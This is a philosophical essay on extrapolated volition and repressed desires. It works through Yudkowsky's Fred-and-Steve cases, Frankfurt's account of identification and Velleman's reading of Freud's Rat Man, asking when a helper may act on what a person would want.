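# Repressed desires and the authority of a person's extrapolated will

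## What it means to extrapolate a person's will

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want under better conditions: if they knew the relevant facts, had longer to think, or had come closer to being the person they wish to be. Several theories in ethics give this hypothetical want more weight than the want a person voices, because people often ask for things out of ignorance or confusion and are no better off for getting them. The term comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a machine far more capable than its makers should act on the wishes humankind would have after improvements of this sort, wherever those wishes agree. He presented the essay as unfinished and noted in it that parts had gone out of date within two days. His proposal first required an account of what it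 is to extrapolate one person's volition, which is a smaller problem but still a hard one.

Extrapolating a person's will is hardest when their attitudes conflict. Someone can sincerely believe that murder is wrong and also have a wish to kill that they have never admitted to themselves. What they would want after longer thought depends on which attitude the improved version of them keeps. Whoever does the extrapolating needs a rule for deciding which one that is, and a reason why anyone should act on the result.

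### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's simplest case involves no inner conflict. Fred wants a diamond, and exactly one of two boxes, A and B, holds one. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred asks for his *decision*. He uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even while pointing at box A.

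A helper who gives Fred box A has done what he asked, yet most people would feel that something has gone wrong. Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways. Fred will be disappointed, and B would have made him happier. He will predictably regret choosing A, but he would not have regretted choosing B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and chose A only because he guessed the diamond was there. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. All four descriptions favor giving Fred box B, but they are different tests and may give different results for a more complicated person. For example, someone may enjoy a habit and never regret it because it has changed what he cares about, even though he would have refused to take it up if he had been fully informed beforehand.

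Even a helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide what to do about it. The helper could tell him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, destroy A with a flamethrower, or let him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Several of these get Fred his diamond, but they treat him very differently.

Fred's case is easy because only a belief is wrong. His goal stays the same throughout, so one can correct the belief and run the choice again. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong co-written by crazy88, describes the general method, which is to take a model of how the person decides, separate their final values from their factual beliefs, put in better beliefs, and see what the model outputs. The post's own example is a person about to drink from a glass of bleach,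 believing it is water, and here too nobody has to ask which of the person's desires is the real one.

### When no fact settles the conflict

Correcting a person's factual beliefs includes correcting beliefs about himself, as well as those about boxes and glasses. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a reference site that covers AI and related philosophy, imagines someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

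This case resembles the diamond case in that correcting a false belief changes the decision, but it needs an assumption that Fred's case did not. The campaigner can learn from the printout that he is bitter, and perhaps also that he would like to be fair, but not which of these should give way. He drops the campaign because he already sides with fairness against bitterness. Another man with the same printout might conclude that he had been too polite about green shoes, and he would not have made a factual mistake. Arbital acknowledges this gap in a parenthesis, where it says that one direction of extrapolation is towards more self-knowledge and more self-control, and that self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others.

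A conflict of this kind need not involve anything dark or hidden. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a person choosing between slices of pizza prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Nothing they could learn about the toppings would break the circle. The article suggests several ways to help them anyway. One could offer all three slices at once and see which they take, find out which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure that the pizza is not poisonous. One could also work out what they would ask for after learning that preferences can be circular, and fall back on another method if the answer varies wildly with how this is explained. These methods may well lead to different slices. With pizza, a somewhat arbitrary choice among them does little harm. But when a moral belief conflicts with a strong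 wish, an equally arbitrary choice would determine what kind of person the extrapolation describes.

### The four improvements

Yudkowsky defines our extrapolated will as what we would wish if we "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together".

The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week's thought, this person would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses "thinking faster" to include thinking better. Knowing more and thinking faster mostly leave a person's ends unchanged. Fred still wants the diamond, and the other person still wants the banana. But after a long conversation about what revenge does to a civilisation, someone might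 no longer want revenge at all.

The third improvement changes a person's ends directly. Yudkowsky holds that everyone is *inconsistent under reflection*, meaning that they have attitudes they would reject or change if they examined them. Extrapolation should therefore include a person's wish to be different. If a man is ashamed of his temper, for example, it should count the wishes of a calmer version of him. This improvement matters most for a divided person, but it is also the least neutral of the four, because the wish to be better is used to settle a conflict in which it is one of the competing attitudes.

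Yudkowsky partly meets this worry by giving the person a say in what the extrapolation takes into account. The procedure would include a first step, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?", before working out what that volition is. The designers then have to decide which Fred answers. If the present Fred answers, he sorts his desires according to his current picture of himself, including its mistakes. If an improved Fred answers, he has already been partly improved in a direction somebody chose.

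Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include people growing up farther together, changing through argument and company, rather than making every decision alone in a padded cell. He hopes that some of these influences make them nicer, and he leaves room for the procedure to ignore those that do not. This seems wise, since company can also teach people to be ashamed of the wrong things.

### Divided desires and uncertain answers

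A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's desire to be rid of her craving for cigarettes. A *disowned desire* is one that a person is aware of but rejects as not really their own. The smoker's craving is disowned if she also regards it as something the addiction does to her. A *repressed desire* is one that a person is unaware of, or doesn't recognise as a desire, because they would find it unacceptable.

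A person cannot report a repressed desire as the smoker can report her craving, so someone else has to infer it from what the person does, dreams or avoids saying, and may be wrong. The person can still have second-order desires that bear on it. For example, they may want not to hate anyone, without knowing that they hate a particular neighbour.

Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how uncertain or remote an extrapolation has become, and calls them ad hoc. Two of them are *spread* and *muddle*. Spread is unpredictability. Your volition has spread if there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute, but not if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Muddle is self-contradiction. Your volition is muddled if you would not want the banana when you got it but would complain indignantly if you didn't get it. Fred's volition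 is also muddled if he flatly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision has zero distance. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the answer incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous, because people can at least argue with an answer they find outrageous. Fred's diamond involves no spread, no muddle and very little distance.

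A person can have an inner conflict without their extrapolated volition being muddled. Someone torn between two attitudes today may be quite certain to settle on one of them after a month's thought, in which case their volition is clear even though they still feel conflicted. Measures such as muddle describe the result of an extrapolation but don't show whether it kept the right attitude.

### The same idea in moral philosophy

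Extrapolated volition is closely related to what philosophers call the *full-information account* of a person's good, which holds that what is good for someone is what they would want, for themselves or for their actual self, if they were fully informed and rational. Richard Brandt published one version in 1979 and Peter Railton another in his article *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines a counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no errors in reasoning about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's position. He doesn't simply ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, someone going to the cinema has reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed counterpart already knows them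 and has no such reason. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Murphy (1999), comparing several such theories, notes that Brandt requires knowledge only of established facts while Railton requires full information, and that only Railton brings in second-order desires. Railton also counts unconscious wants among a person's subjective interests, so a repressed desire enters his account on the same footing as a craving for milk, subject to A+'s judgment. In the post on ideal advisers, crazy88 and the co-author argue that these philosophers differ from Yudkowsky in wanting to define a person's good, which requires a plausible answer for every case, whereas he wants a technique for finding it out,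 which can tolerate some errors. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since Arbital presents extrapolated volition as an account of what "right" means.

### Ownership, help and authority

Suppose Paul is training for a marathon on an injured knee. Every morning he feels a strong desire to stay in bed and rest. He despises this desire, which he says is laziness and has nothing to do with who he is. His partner can see that he ought to rest and wonders whether to hide his running shoes.

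The *ownership question* is whether the desire to rest is Paul's own. Paul says it isn't, so by his own present account the desire is disowned. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt have tried to say what makes a desire a person's own, a relation they call *identification*. Some of them might overrule Paul, but his answer at least deserves to be taken seriously. The *help question* is whether satisfying the desire would help him. It plainly would, because his knee needs rest and he won't run a marathon without it. The *authority question* is whether his partner may act on the desire by hiding his shoes. For a competent adult with a sore knee, the answer is surely no. If Paul had asked her in January to hide them should his knee ever swell, she might be entitled to do it. His request would change only the answer to the authority question.

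People most easily mistake an answer to the help question for an answer to the authority question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* rejects this inference on logical grounds. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so one could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people while forbidding all paternalistic interference. Yudkowsky's reason for caution is more practical. He argues that, between human beings, a helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too fond of meddling in others' lives for those others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter. Yudkowsky grants that society recognises exceptions, such as parents with their children.

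Yudkowsky does not apply the rule unchanged to a helper with superhuman powers. A genie might warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grant it anyway when Fred orders it to stop its insolent backtalk. The genie would have respected Fred's decision exactly. Yudkowsky denies that giving Fred such a genie would help him, and he sees little moral difference between killing a man that way and shooting him.

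## Fred, who wants to kill Steve and believes murder is wrong

To explain what he means by our being "more the people we wished we were", Yudkowsky tells two short stories in which Fred, from the diamond example, wants to murder a man named Steve. In one, Fred's desire to murder Steve is deeply repressed, and he consciously believes murder is wrong. In the other, Fred has decided to murder Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The stories appear together and are easy to confuse, but Fred is divided in a different way in each, and Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from each.

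### The repressed desire

Yudkowsky says of the repressed desire only that he does not call it "helping Fred" to murder Steve on Fred's behalf. He adds that he would refuse to murder Steve anyway, since he is a private citizen with his own ethics and need not help people in ways that conflict with them. But he sets that refusal aside to consider only whether the murder would count as help, and he concludes that it would not.

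This answers only the help question. Yudkowsky doesn't say that the desire is foreign to Fred, so he leaves the ownership question open. He also doesn't say what anyone should do about the desire. The verdict is compatible with a helper telling Fred about it, saying nothing, or trying to rid him of it.

He offers no argument for it, probably because few readers would disagree. One possible argument is that Fred's conviction is conscious, his desire is not, and a conscious conviction should always prevail over a repressed desire. A milder case on Arbital supports the same conclusion. Its list of unhelpful ways to treat someone with circular pizza preferences includes serving them pepperoni, which they would enjoy most, even though they are vegetarian. Their beliefs about eating meat affect what counts as helping them.

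However, this would go badly wrong as a general rule. Suppose Ruth sincerely believes that a daughter who leaves the family shop betrays her parents, but has a repressed desire to leave and study music. Like Fred, she has a conscious moral conviction and a hidden desire that conflicts with it. Yet helping Ruth leave might be the kindest thing anyone could do for her, and it would be rash to rule it out before learning more. So if murdering Steve plainly doesn't help Fred, there must be some reason beyond the conflict between his conviction and his desire.

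Yudkowsky suggests a better test when he writes about himself. He says he does not blindly accept new parts of himself that he discovers, but that there may be good in him that he does not realise and "would acknowledge if shown". Applying this test means asking what Ruth and Fred would think of their desires once they saw them. Ruth might be relieved, while Fred would presumably be appalled. The test fits most people's judgment of both cases, but a first reaction is weak evidence, because people also recoil in shame from desires they later come to accept.

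### The decision to kill

In the other story, Fred knows that he wants Steve dead but is wrong about why. He also holds a narrower moral belief, that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. This belief leaves room for killing someone to protect others, which is what he thinks he is doing, so he feels no conflict. To find one, Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind, which humans can't do.

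Fred's belief about hatred proves little by itself, because a man can hold it and still, with a clear conscience, kill someone he considers dangerous. The belief matters only if hatred actually motivates him.

Fred also hopes to grow someday into "a celestial being of pure energy" who won't hate anyone. Such beings belong to the mythology of the imaginary islands he comes from. In Yudkowsky's extrapolation of Fred's growth, the wish to be free of hatred deepens over the years, even after Fred realises that the celestial beings are a myth. If he had wanted to stop hating only in order to become such a being, his wish would have depended on a mistake, as his request for box A did, and would have disappeared once he learned the truth. Since it survives, he must have some other reason for it. The wish's growing strength matters less, because hatreds can also deepen. If Fred's hatred of Steve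 grew instead, this would hardly show that he ought to have Steve killed.

Fred wants to kill Steve because he "hates Steve's guts", and his other reasons are rationalisations. Yudkowsky does not say that these reasons are false, and Steve may well hurt other people. They are rationalisations because they aren't what moves Fred. One can check this by imagining Fred with less hatred but the same beliefs about Steve. If concern for Steve's victims had driven his decision, he would still want to stop Steve, by killing him if necessary. In Yudkowsky's story, he instead repudiates the desire to kill Steve.

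This makes Fred's will harder to extrapolate than in the diamond case, where only a belief needed correcting. A commenter replying to Loynd in an online exchange about extrapolated volition said that the method works to the extent that a person's beliefs and desires are separate. Fred's are not separate, because his hatred helps sustain his belief that he is acting for other people's sake.

Finally, the less hateful Fred is horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include his decision to kill Steve. He calls this a medium-distance volition. But he suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would consider the distance short and think of Fred's regret after losing his hatred much like his regret after learning where the diamond was.

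The comparison leaves out a difference between the two cases. Fred regrets choosing box A because he has learned something about it, but he repudiates the killing after someone has made him less hateful, which may teach him nothing new about Steve. Reducing the hatred is a sound way to find out what caused the decision, and one could do the same with any motive. But Yudkowsky also treats the calmer Fred's judgment as a guide to what Fred wants, so he needs a reason to trust the calmer Fred over the angry one.

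### Reducing his conscience instead

Suppose someone weakens Fred's conscience but leaves his hatred as it is. Fred might then repudiate his scruples. He might be embarrassed that he ever needed a public-spirited excuse, and horrified that he nearly let Steve live. If Fred had to give up any attitude he would repudiate after a change in his feelings, he would have to give up his conscience, and killing Steve would belong to his volition.

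Fred's horror doesn't show which of the two changes has occurred, since either could produce it. Yudkowsky himself points out that Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of life in 2000, including interracial marriage, and he questions whether the past should have a veto over the future. People with different values often horrify each other, so their horror alone doesn't show who is right.

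LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, an article on extrapolated volition as a theory of what is right, imagines a pill that makes you want to kill people. Taking it would not make killing right, because "right" refers to what your actual mind would arrive at when extrapolated, and the pill does not change what you meant by the word. You would just want to do something other than what is right. Reducing Fred's conscience looks much like giving him this pill. But reducing his hatred also changes his feelings without giving him any new fact or argument, so the example is equally a reason not to defer automatically to the calmer Fred. The article uses conditions that people would themselves endorse to separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds", such as a pattern of rotating pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. Applying this distinction to Fred requires knowing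 which of the two changes he endorses.

Fred hopes to be free of hatred, and nothing in the story suggests that he hopes to be free of his conscience. This is the best reason for reducing his hatred and not his conscience, and it comes from Fred himself. But it is weaker than it seems, because he hopes to be free of hatred *someday*. He can sincerely hope for that and still want to go on hating Steve this week. He may even believe that he will stop hating once Steve is dead.

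The difference also depends on the kind of man Fred is. A hypothetical man, Karl, admires hardness and hopes to become a warrior spirit who pities no one. His wish deepens over the years, even after he learns that warrior spirits don't exist. Karl has decided to spare Steve, and says he is doing so because a killing would upset the village. That reason is a rationalisation. He is actually sparing Steve out of pity, which he believes is never a good reason to spare an enemy. If he felt less pity, he would reject the decision and despise his earlier self. The same argument made about Fred, applied step by step to Karl, leads to the conclusion that Karl's volition does not include sparing Steve.

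The method itself therefore contains no objection to murder, and the objection in this case is Fred's own. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were. By this definition Karl becomes more humane as he loses his pity, although the word usually suggests kindness. Writers dispute whether many real people would stay like Karl after long reflection. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (habryka, 2026; CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition") argues that even a ruthless ruler's extrapolated will would probably turn out well, though several commenters disagree.

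One might instead justify reducing Fred's hatred on the grounds that it leads him to misdescribe his own motive. A person who wants to think clearly has reason to be rid of such an influence, whether or not hatred is bad. But the same reasoning would count against Fred's conscience in the story of the repressed desire, where he is wrong about himself because his belief that murder is wrong makes the desire unacceptable to him.

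If the problem is Fred's mistake about himself, the obvious remedy is to tell him the truth and leave his feelings alone. Suppose someone convinces him that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred. He is as angry as before, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he can no longer tell himself he has another reason. He may well give up the plan. Better knowledge is then enough to reach Yudkowsky's conclusion, without reducing his hatred. Yudkowsky's general description of an ideal extrapolation is close to this. One would insert new knowledge into a person's mind, have them think for a year, and see what their opinion was after fifty years of growing up. No observer has to choose an emotion and turn it down. If the informed Fred still wants to kill Steve, the case for reducing his hatred has to rest on his wish to be rid of it.

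### Who chooses what to include

Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to bias the extrapolation towards positive emotions by including people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. He replies that the proposer used a human mind to judge that compassion is positive and hatred is not. Yudkowsky would rather extrapolate people's capacity to make such judgments than have programmers guess at the right list of emotions. The programmers would then need to find out what Fred thinks of his hatred, rather than develop their own theory of what is wrong with it.

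This is the purpose of the filter question, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" If the present Fred answers, his answer depends heavily on how someone describes the desire to him. He would agree to include a desire to stop Steve from hurting people but would probably refuse to include a desire to kill a man out of hatred, even though both descriptions refer to the same desire. An honest questioner would give him the accurate description, but nobody can know which one is accurate without examining how he reached his decision. Yudkowsky puts the filter question before the extrapolation, but in this case part of the extrapolation has to come first. When Fred's desire is repressed, his present answer is even less useful, because he would deny having the desire.

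Asking an improved Fred instead is circular, because what he is like depends on which desires we have already included. Yudkowsky recognises this kind of circularity in his reply to a correspondent who suggests that the volition of a wise minority may be a better goal. He asks how anyone can tell who is wiser, and says that you cannot ask what definition of the nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. Until someone defines the word, nobody can work out what a flongier person would be like, or what definition that person would choose.

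Yudkowsky's solution is to proceed in steps from what he calls "the foothills of your current self", because the extrapolation cannot rely on the volition it is trying to reach. You first ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, since those improvements don't require a definition of wisdom. You then ask what definition the resulting person would choose, and repeat this until the answer settles, keeping track of the growing distance from your current self. Let F₀ be the present Fred and F₁ be Fred with more knowledge and better thinking. F₂ is then whoever F₁ would become by the standard F₁ chooses, and F₃ is whoever F₂ would become by F₂'s standard, so no version of Fred sets the standard that produces him.

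F₀ thinks he is protecting people. F₁ hates Steve as much as ever, but he knows that he does, knows that there are no celestial beings, and still wishes he were free of hatred. If F₁ would choose to lose his hatred, F₂ is the calmer Fred who looks back in horror. F₁ must make this choice while he still has the hatred. Otherwise the calmer Fred would be approving the change that produced him, and a Fred without a conscience might likewise approve of losing it. Making the choice first avoids this circularity and gives a reason for reducing Fred's hatred that does not apply to his conscience. This answer is sufficient for Fred as Yudkowsky describes him, provided that F₁ would give up his hatred of Steve now rather than someday.

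The procedure is not sufficient for everyone, because it lets each version of a person judge the next, and the earliest version may judge badly. If Ruth's parents had taught her to despise ambition, she might discover her wish to study music and choose to lose it, and every later Ruth might be glad that she had. The outcome may also depend on which step comes first. Yudkowsky grants that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can make the result less predictable, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become can affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions".

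### From a better self to better self-control

Later statements of the idea describe this improvement differently. Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition, marked as last updated in August 2023, replaces the phrase about the people we wished we were with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control or a better ability to modify ourselves. Perfect self-knowledge would show Fred that he hates Steve, and this may be enough to change his mind. We would not have to assume anything about what a better Fred would be like.

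Self-control is more ambiguous. More of it might help Fred master his hatred, but it might also help him master the qualms that make his hand shake, which would make it easier to kill Steve. The ability to modify himself is more useful here. In the 2004 story, an observer works out what would happen if Fred's hatred diminished. Under the later wording, one could ask what a fully informed Fred would change about himself if he could. Fred himself would then choose between his hatred and his conscience, although he would still have both when he chose.

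Arbital also describes a fallback that could exclude Fred's wish to kill, regardless of what he thought of it. The system would first extrapolate the will of everyone on Earth, and the extrapolated will of the project's contributors would then approve or reject the result. If the result was rejected, the system would try again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would act without caring about others if they had unchecked power. Arbital describes this as a kind of poetic justice, since people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally can't complain when others unilaterally exclude that part of them. The filter would presumably remove the wish to kill Steve from Karl as well as from Fred. But its justification is based on how people may treat one another, not on what Karl wants. One could favour it as a safeguard for humanity and still think that it misrepresents Karl's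 own will.

The case has had less attention than the theory around it. The forum LessWrong's summary page on Yudkowsky's proposal, last edited in April 2026, retells the story of the diamond but leaves out Steve. The diamond story shows extrapolation correcting a mistaken guess, so readers who know only that page won't have seen it used to decide between a person's own attitudes.

### Acting on Fred's volition

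Even if Fred's volition excludes the killing, that does not by itself entitle anyone to act in his name. Yudkowsky requires ready agreement between friends, and Fred would not readily agree with a medium-distance volition. Suppose a friend explains to Fred that he is acting out of hatred. Fred listens, disagrees, and reaches for his rifle. If she has already hidden the ammunition, she cannot claim to be carrying out his will.

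She should still hide it, because Steve wants to live. She doesn't need to extrapolate anyone's volition to know that, and her right to interfere doesn't depend on what a calmer Fred would say. She would learn from the extrapolation only whether hiding it is also a kindness to Fred. The extrapolation would matter much more if Fred's conflict concerned only his own life, because she would then be protecting no one else and would need another justification for overruling him.

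Yudkowsky proposes that a machine acting on behalf of humanity should be conservative about saying "yes" and listen carefully for "no". An extrapolated wish should count for less the more distant or unpredictable it is, and a wish that something be done should lose force much faster than a warning against doing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. This is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

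Yudkowsky states the rule for humanity as a whole. Applied to Fred alone, it distinguishes between reducing his hatred and reducing his conscience, and it does so without relying on his ideals. The calmer Fred warns against an act that nobody can undo, whereas the Fred without a conscience recommends it. Someone equally unsure of both versions of Fred should heed the warning, since Fred can reconsider for as long as Steve is alive. But much of a conscience's role is to forbid things, so a general preference for "no" would often favour a person's conscience whether or not it was sound. It might keep Ruth in the shop for life. Caution is right in Fred's case because death is permanent, whereas Ruth could try music for a year and come back.

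Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reclassifies the rule as one that might suit a "Nice Place to Live", meaning a society that chose to go on living under the system. It would belong in the initial design only if it did not make that design too hard to replace. He worries that if large changes required almost everyone to agree, humanity would be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. This is a good reason not to build the rule into a constitution, but it does not weaken the case for caution about killing Steve.

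He writes that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition "has no moral authority", and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it, since the extrapolation might have gone wrong or a different initial design might have given a different answer. He is harsher about people who argue with their own extrapolated volition. He calls this silly and even dangerous, because they would be inventing arguments against the conclusions they would otherwise have reached. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to friends, for whom Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter, unless we distinguish what Fred would really conclude from what someone says he would conclude. Fred may have little reason to resist a conclusion he would really reach, but in practice he only hears about it from someone else, who may be mistaken or may want something from him.

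Even if Fred's volition could be extrapolated with perfect reliability, no one would be obliged to help him fulfill it. Yudkowsky says he highly values other people getting what they want, but he would decline to help with some things even if people wanted them with "coherent volitions", and he thinks it proper for the machine to decline too. If Fred knew everything about himself, had no illusions left and still wanted Steve dead, killing Steve might be part of his volition, but Yudkowsky could still refuse to help.

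## Freud's patient who disowned his hatred of his father

Yudkowsky leaves open whether Fred's repressed wish to kill Steve is Fred's own. One of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's answers to this kind of question is that a person can make a desire external to himself by firmly taking sides against it. In *Identification and Identity*, Velleman (2001) objected that a patient of Sigmund Freud's had done something very similar with his hatred of his father, and that it had made him ill.

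### Wanting to want

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a drug addict who craves the drug but also wants to stay off it. He wants the desire to stay off it to be the one that moves him to act, and Frankfurt calls this further desire a *second-order volition*. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt says that if the craving wins anyway, this unwilling addict can meaningfully claim that the force moving him is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will. A *wanton* can have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which wins.

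Frankfurt's main purpose was to explain free will. As MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) summarizes his theory, people exercise free will when they bring their will into line with their second-order volitions. The unwilling addict fails to do this, although he acts on one of his desires whether or not he takes the drug. The theory also suggests a rule for ownership, that a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, they endorse acting on it. By this rule, the craving is not the addict's own.

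The rule is harder to apply to a repressed desire. The addict can endorse or reject his craving, but Fred can't do either with a wish he doesn't know he has. We could ask what he would think if he found out, but we would then face the earlier problem of which version of Fred should answer.

Gary Watson raised a more basic objection in *Free Agency* (1975). A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't explain why it should take priority. Ruth's upbringing, for example, might make her wish that she didn't long to study music. That wish isn't more her own than the longing just because it is about the longing. A third-order desire in favour of the wish would need the same defence. In *Identification* (2009), a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt, Holton likewise finds it unclear why people should specially identify with their higher-order desires. Watson proposed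 looking at what a person values, as distinct from what merely motivates them. This explains why the addict's judgment that the drug is ruining his life matters more than his craving. It would help Ruth less, since her parents could have taught her a value as easily as a desire.

### Deciding against a desire

Frankfurt later explained identification in terms of a decision. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, he considers someone who keeps checking a sum. The person could go on forever, but at some point he stops because he expects that further checking would only confirm the answer. Frankfurt thinks a person can likewise commit himself to a desire without appealing to desires of ever higher orders. Holton doubts that identification takes so much confidence, since someone might identify with a belief while allowing that he may revise it later.

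When a person's desires conflict, sometimes he only has to decide which to satisfy first. But sometimes he decides against satisfying one of them at all. Frankfurt says that he then does more than rank that desire lower, and expels it "as an outlaw". The desire may remain, and may still be strong, but it now conflicts with the person himself, who has sided with the competing desire. A person who is fully resolved in this way is *wholehearted*, even if the inner opposition continues. Frankfurt calls ambivalence a disease of the will and compares resolving it to a body healing itself of an infection, except that the person need not eliminate the unwanted desire.

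Holton points out that such decisions may fail to make a person consistent. Someone could decide for A over B, B over C, and C over A, like the person choosing pizza toppings. If they permanently rule out the option they reject in each comparison, the one left depends on which comparison came first. In a later essay, *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt himself denies that people can escape ambivalence by an act of will. A divided person therefore can't become wholehearted just because someone advises it.

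### Lanzer and the rats

Freud published the case in 1909 as *Notes upon a Case of Obsessional Neurosis*. The patient, known as the Rat Man, was Ernst Lanzer, a 29-year-old lawyer who first came to Freud on 1 October 1907. *Horror at Pleasure of His Own* (Künstlicher, 1998) retells the case and compares the published version with Freud's working notes. Lanzer said that he had suffered from obsessions since childhood, and especially intensely for the last four years. He feared that something might happen to a lady he admired and to his father, although his father had been dead for years. He also had impulses to cut his own throat, and he imposed prohibitions on himself, some of them about trivial things.

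A few months earlier, on army manoeuvres, a captain with a taste for cruelty had told Lanzer about a punishment in which rats bore into a prisoner's body from an upturned pot. Lanzer immediately had the idea that this was happening to someone dear to him. He assured Freud that such thoughts were "entirely foreign and repugnant to him". Freud thought he saw in Lanzer's face horror at a pleasure that Lanzer didn't know he felt.

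That evening the captain handed Lanzer a parcel and told him to repay a lieutenant who had paid the charges on it. Lanzer immediately thought that he must not repay the money, or the rat punishment would happen to his father and the lady. Then he felt commanded to repay it. He argued both sides at length in his sessions with Freud, although he knew all along that the village postmistress had paid the charges.

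Lanzer also felt guilty about his father's death. He had gone to bed at half past eleven that night, believing there was no immediate danger, and woken at one to learn that his father was dead. A year and a half later, after an aunt died, the guilt became so severe that he treated himself as a criminal. A friend told him he was exaggerating. Freud told him that the guilt was justified but belonged to something else that he was unaware of, and hinted at a wish for his father's death. Lanzer asked how the guilt could be justified when he had never committed any crime against his father.

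Lanzer remembered thoughts that might have been wishes for his father to die. At twelve, he was in love with a friend's sister, and it occurred to him that she might be kinder to him if he suffered some misfortune, such as his father's death. He insisted that this was only a train of thought. Freud asked why he had rejected the idea so firmly if it wasn't a wish, and Lanzer replied that he had rejected it because of what it was about. That is a reasonable answer, because people recoil from terrible ideas whether or not they want them to come true.

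Lanzer was aware of most of the relevant thoughts and feelings. Velleman describes Lanzer's repression as a sustained practice of misinterpreting himself. He kept the thoughts of harm but disconnected them from any wish, and he kept the hostile feelings but directed them at himself and at other people, including Freud. He once told Freud about a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing, though he did not recognise himself as the person who had done it. If Freud was right that Lanzer hated his father, Lanzer had repressed the hatred in the sense that he did not recognise it as his own, though he could report many of its effects.

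### Velleman's diagnosis

At first, the case seems to support Frankfurt's view that ambivalence is a disease. Freud describes a battle between Lanzer's love and hate for the same person, which split his personality into a loving self and a hating self. Freud uses the split to explain why Lanzer repeatedly did things and then undid them.

Velleman replies that Freud blames the neurosis on how Lanzer dealt with his ambivalence. Most people feel some hostility towards parents they love, and they don't all fall ill. Lanzer, however, acknowledged only his love and repressed the hatred he had felt since childhood. Because he kept the two feelings apart, neither could moderate the other, and they went on pulling him violently in opposite directions.

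Lanzer repressed his hatred to dissociate himself from it, and dissociation is what Frankfurt prescribes for ambivalence. Freud remarks that an erotic wish Lanzer had felt as a child was not yet compulsive, because he did not yet regard it as foreign to himself. On this account, treating a wish as foreign helps make it compulsive. Velleman concludes that Lanzer suffered from "something like Frankfurt's cure".

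Frankfurt's obvious defence, which Velleman acknowledges, is that he never recommended repression. Lanzer removed the hatred from his understanding of himself, whereas Frankfurt would have had him recognise it and consciously reject it. Velleman replies that this would hardly have been healthier. He thinks Lanzer's mistake was trying to separate his hatred from his love at all, and that Lanzer should have accepted his hostility as part of himself.

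He defends this as common sense that does not depend on Freud's theories about childhood sexuality, or even on repression. When we are angry with someone we love, we should begin by letting the anger mix with our other feelings about that person. If we isolate it, it stays as it was and may come out impulsively. But letting it mix is frightening. A son may fear that if he lets himself feel his hatred, it will destroy his love and make him do things that his love would otherwise prevent.

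### Repressing a hatred and rejecting it

Velleman's argument is persuasive until he claims that consciously rejecting the hatred would have been little better than repressing it. Lanzer's case cannot support this claim, because Lanzer never consciously rejected his hatred. He failed to recognise it and also kept it apart from his love. Even if the combination made him ill, we cannot tell from his case whether keeping the feelings apart would have harmed him if he had recognised them.

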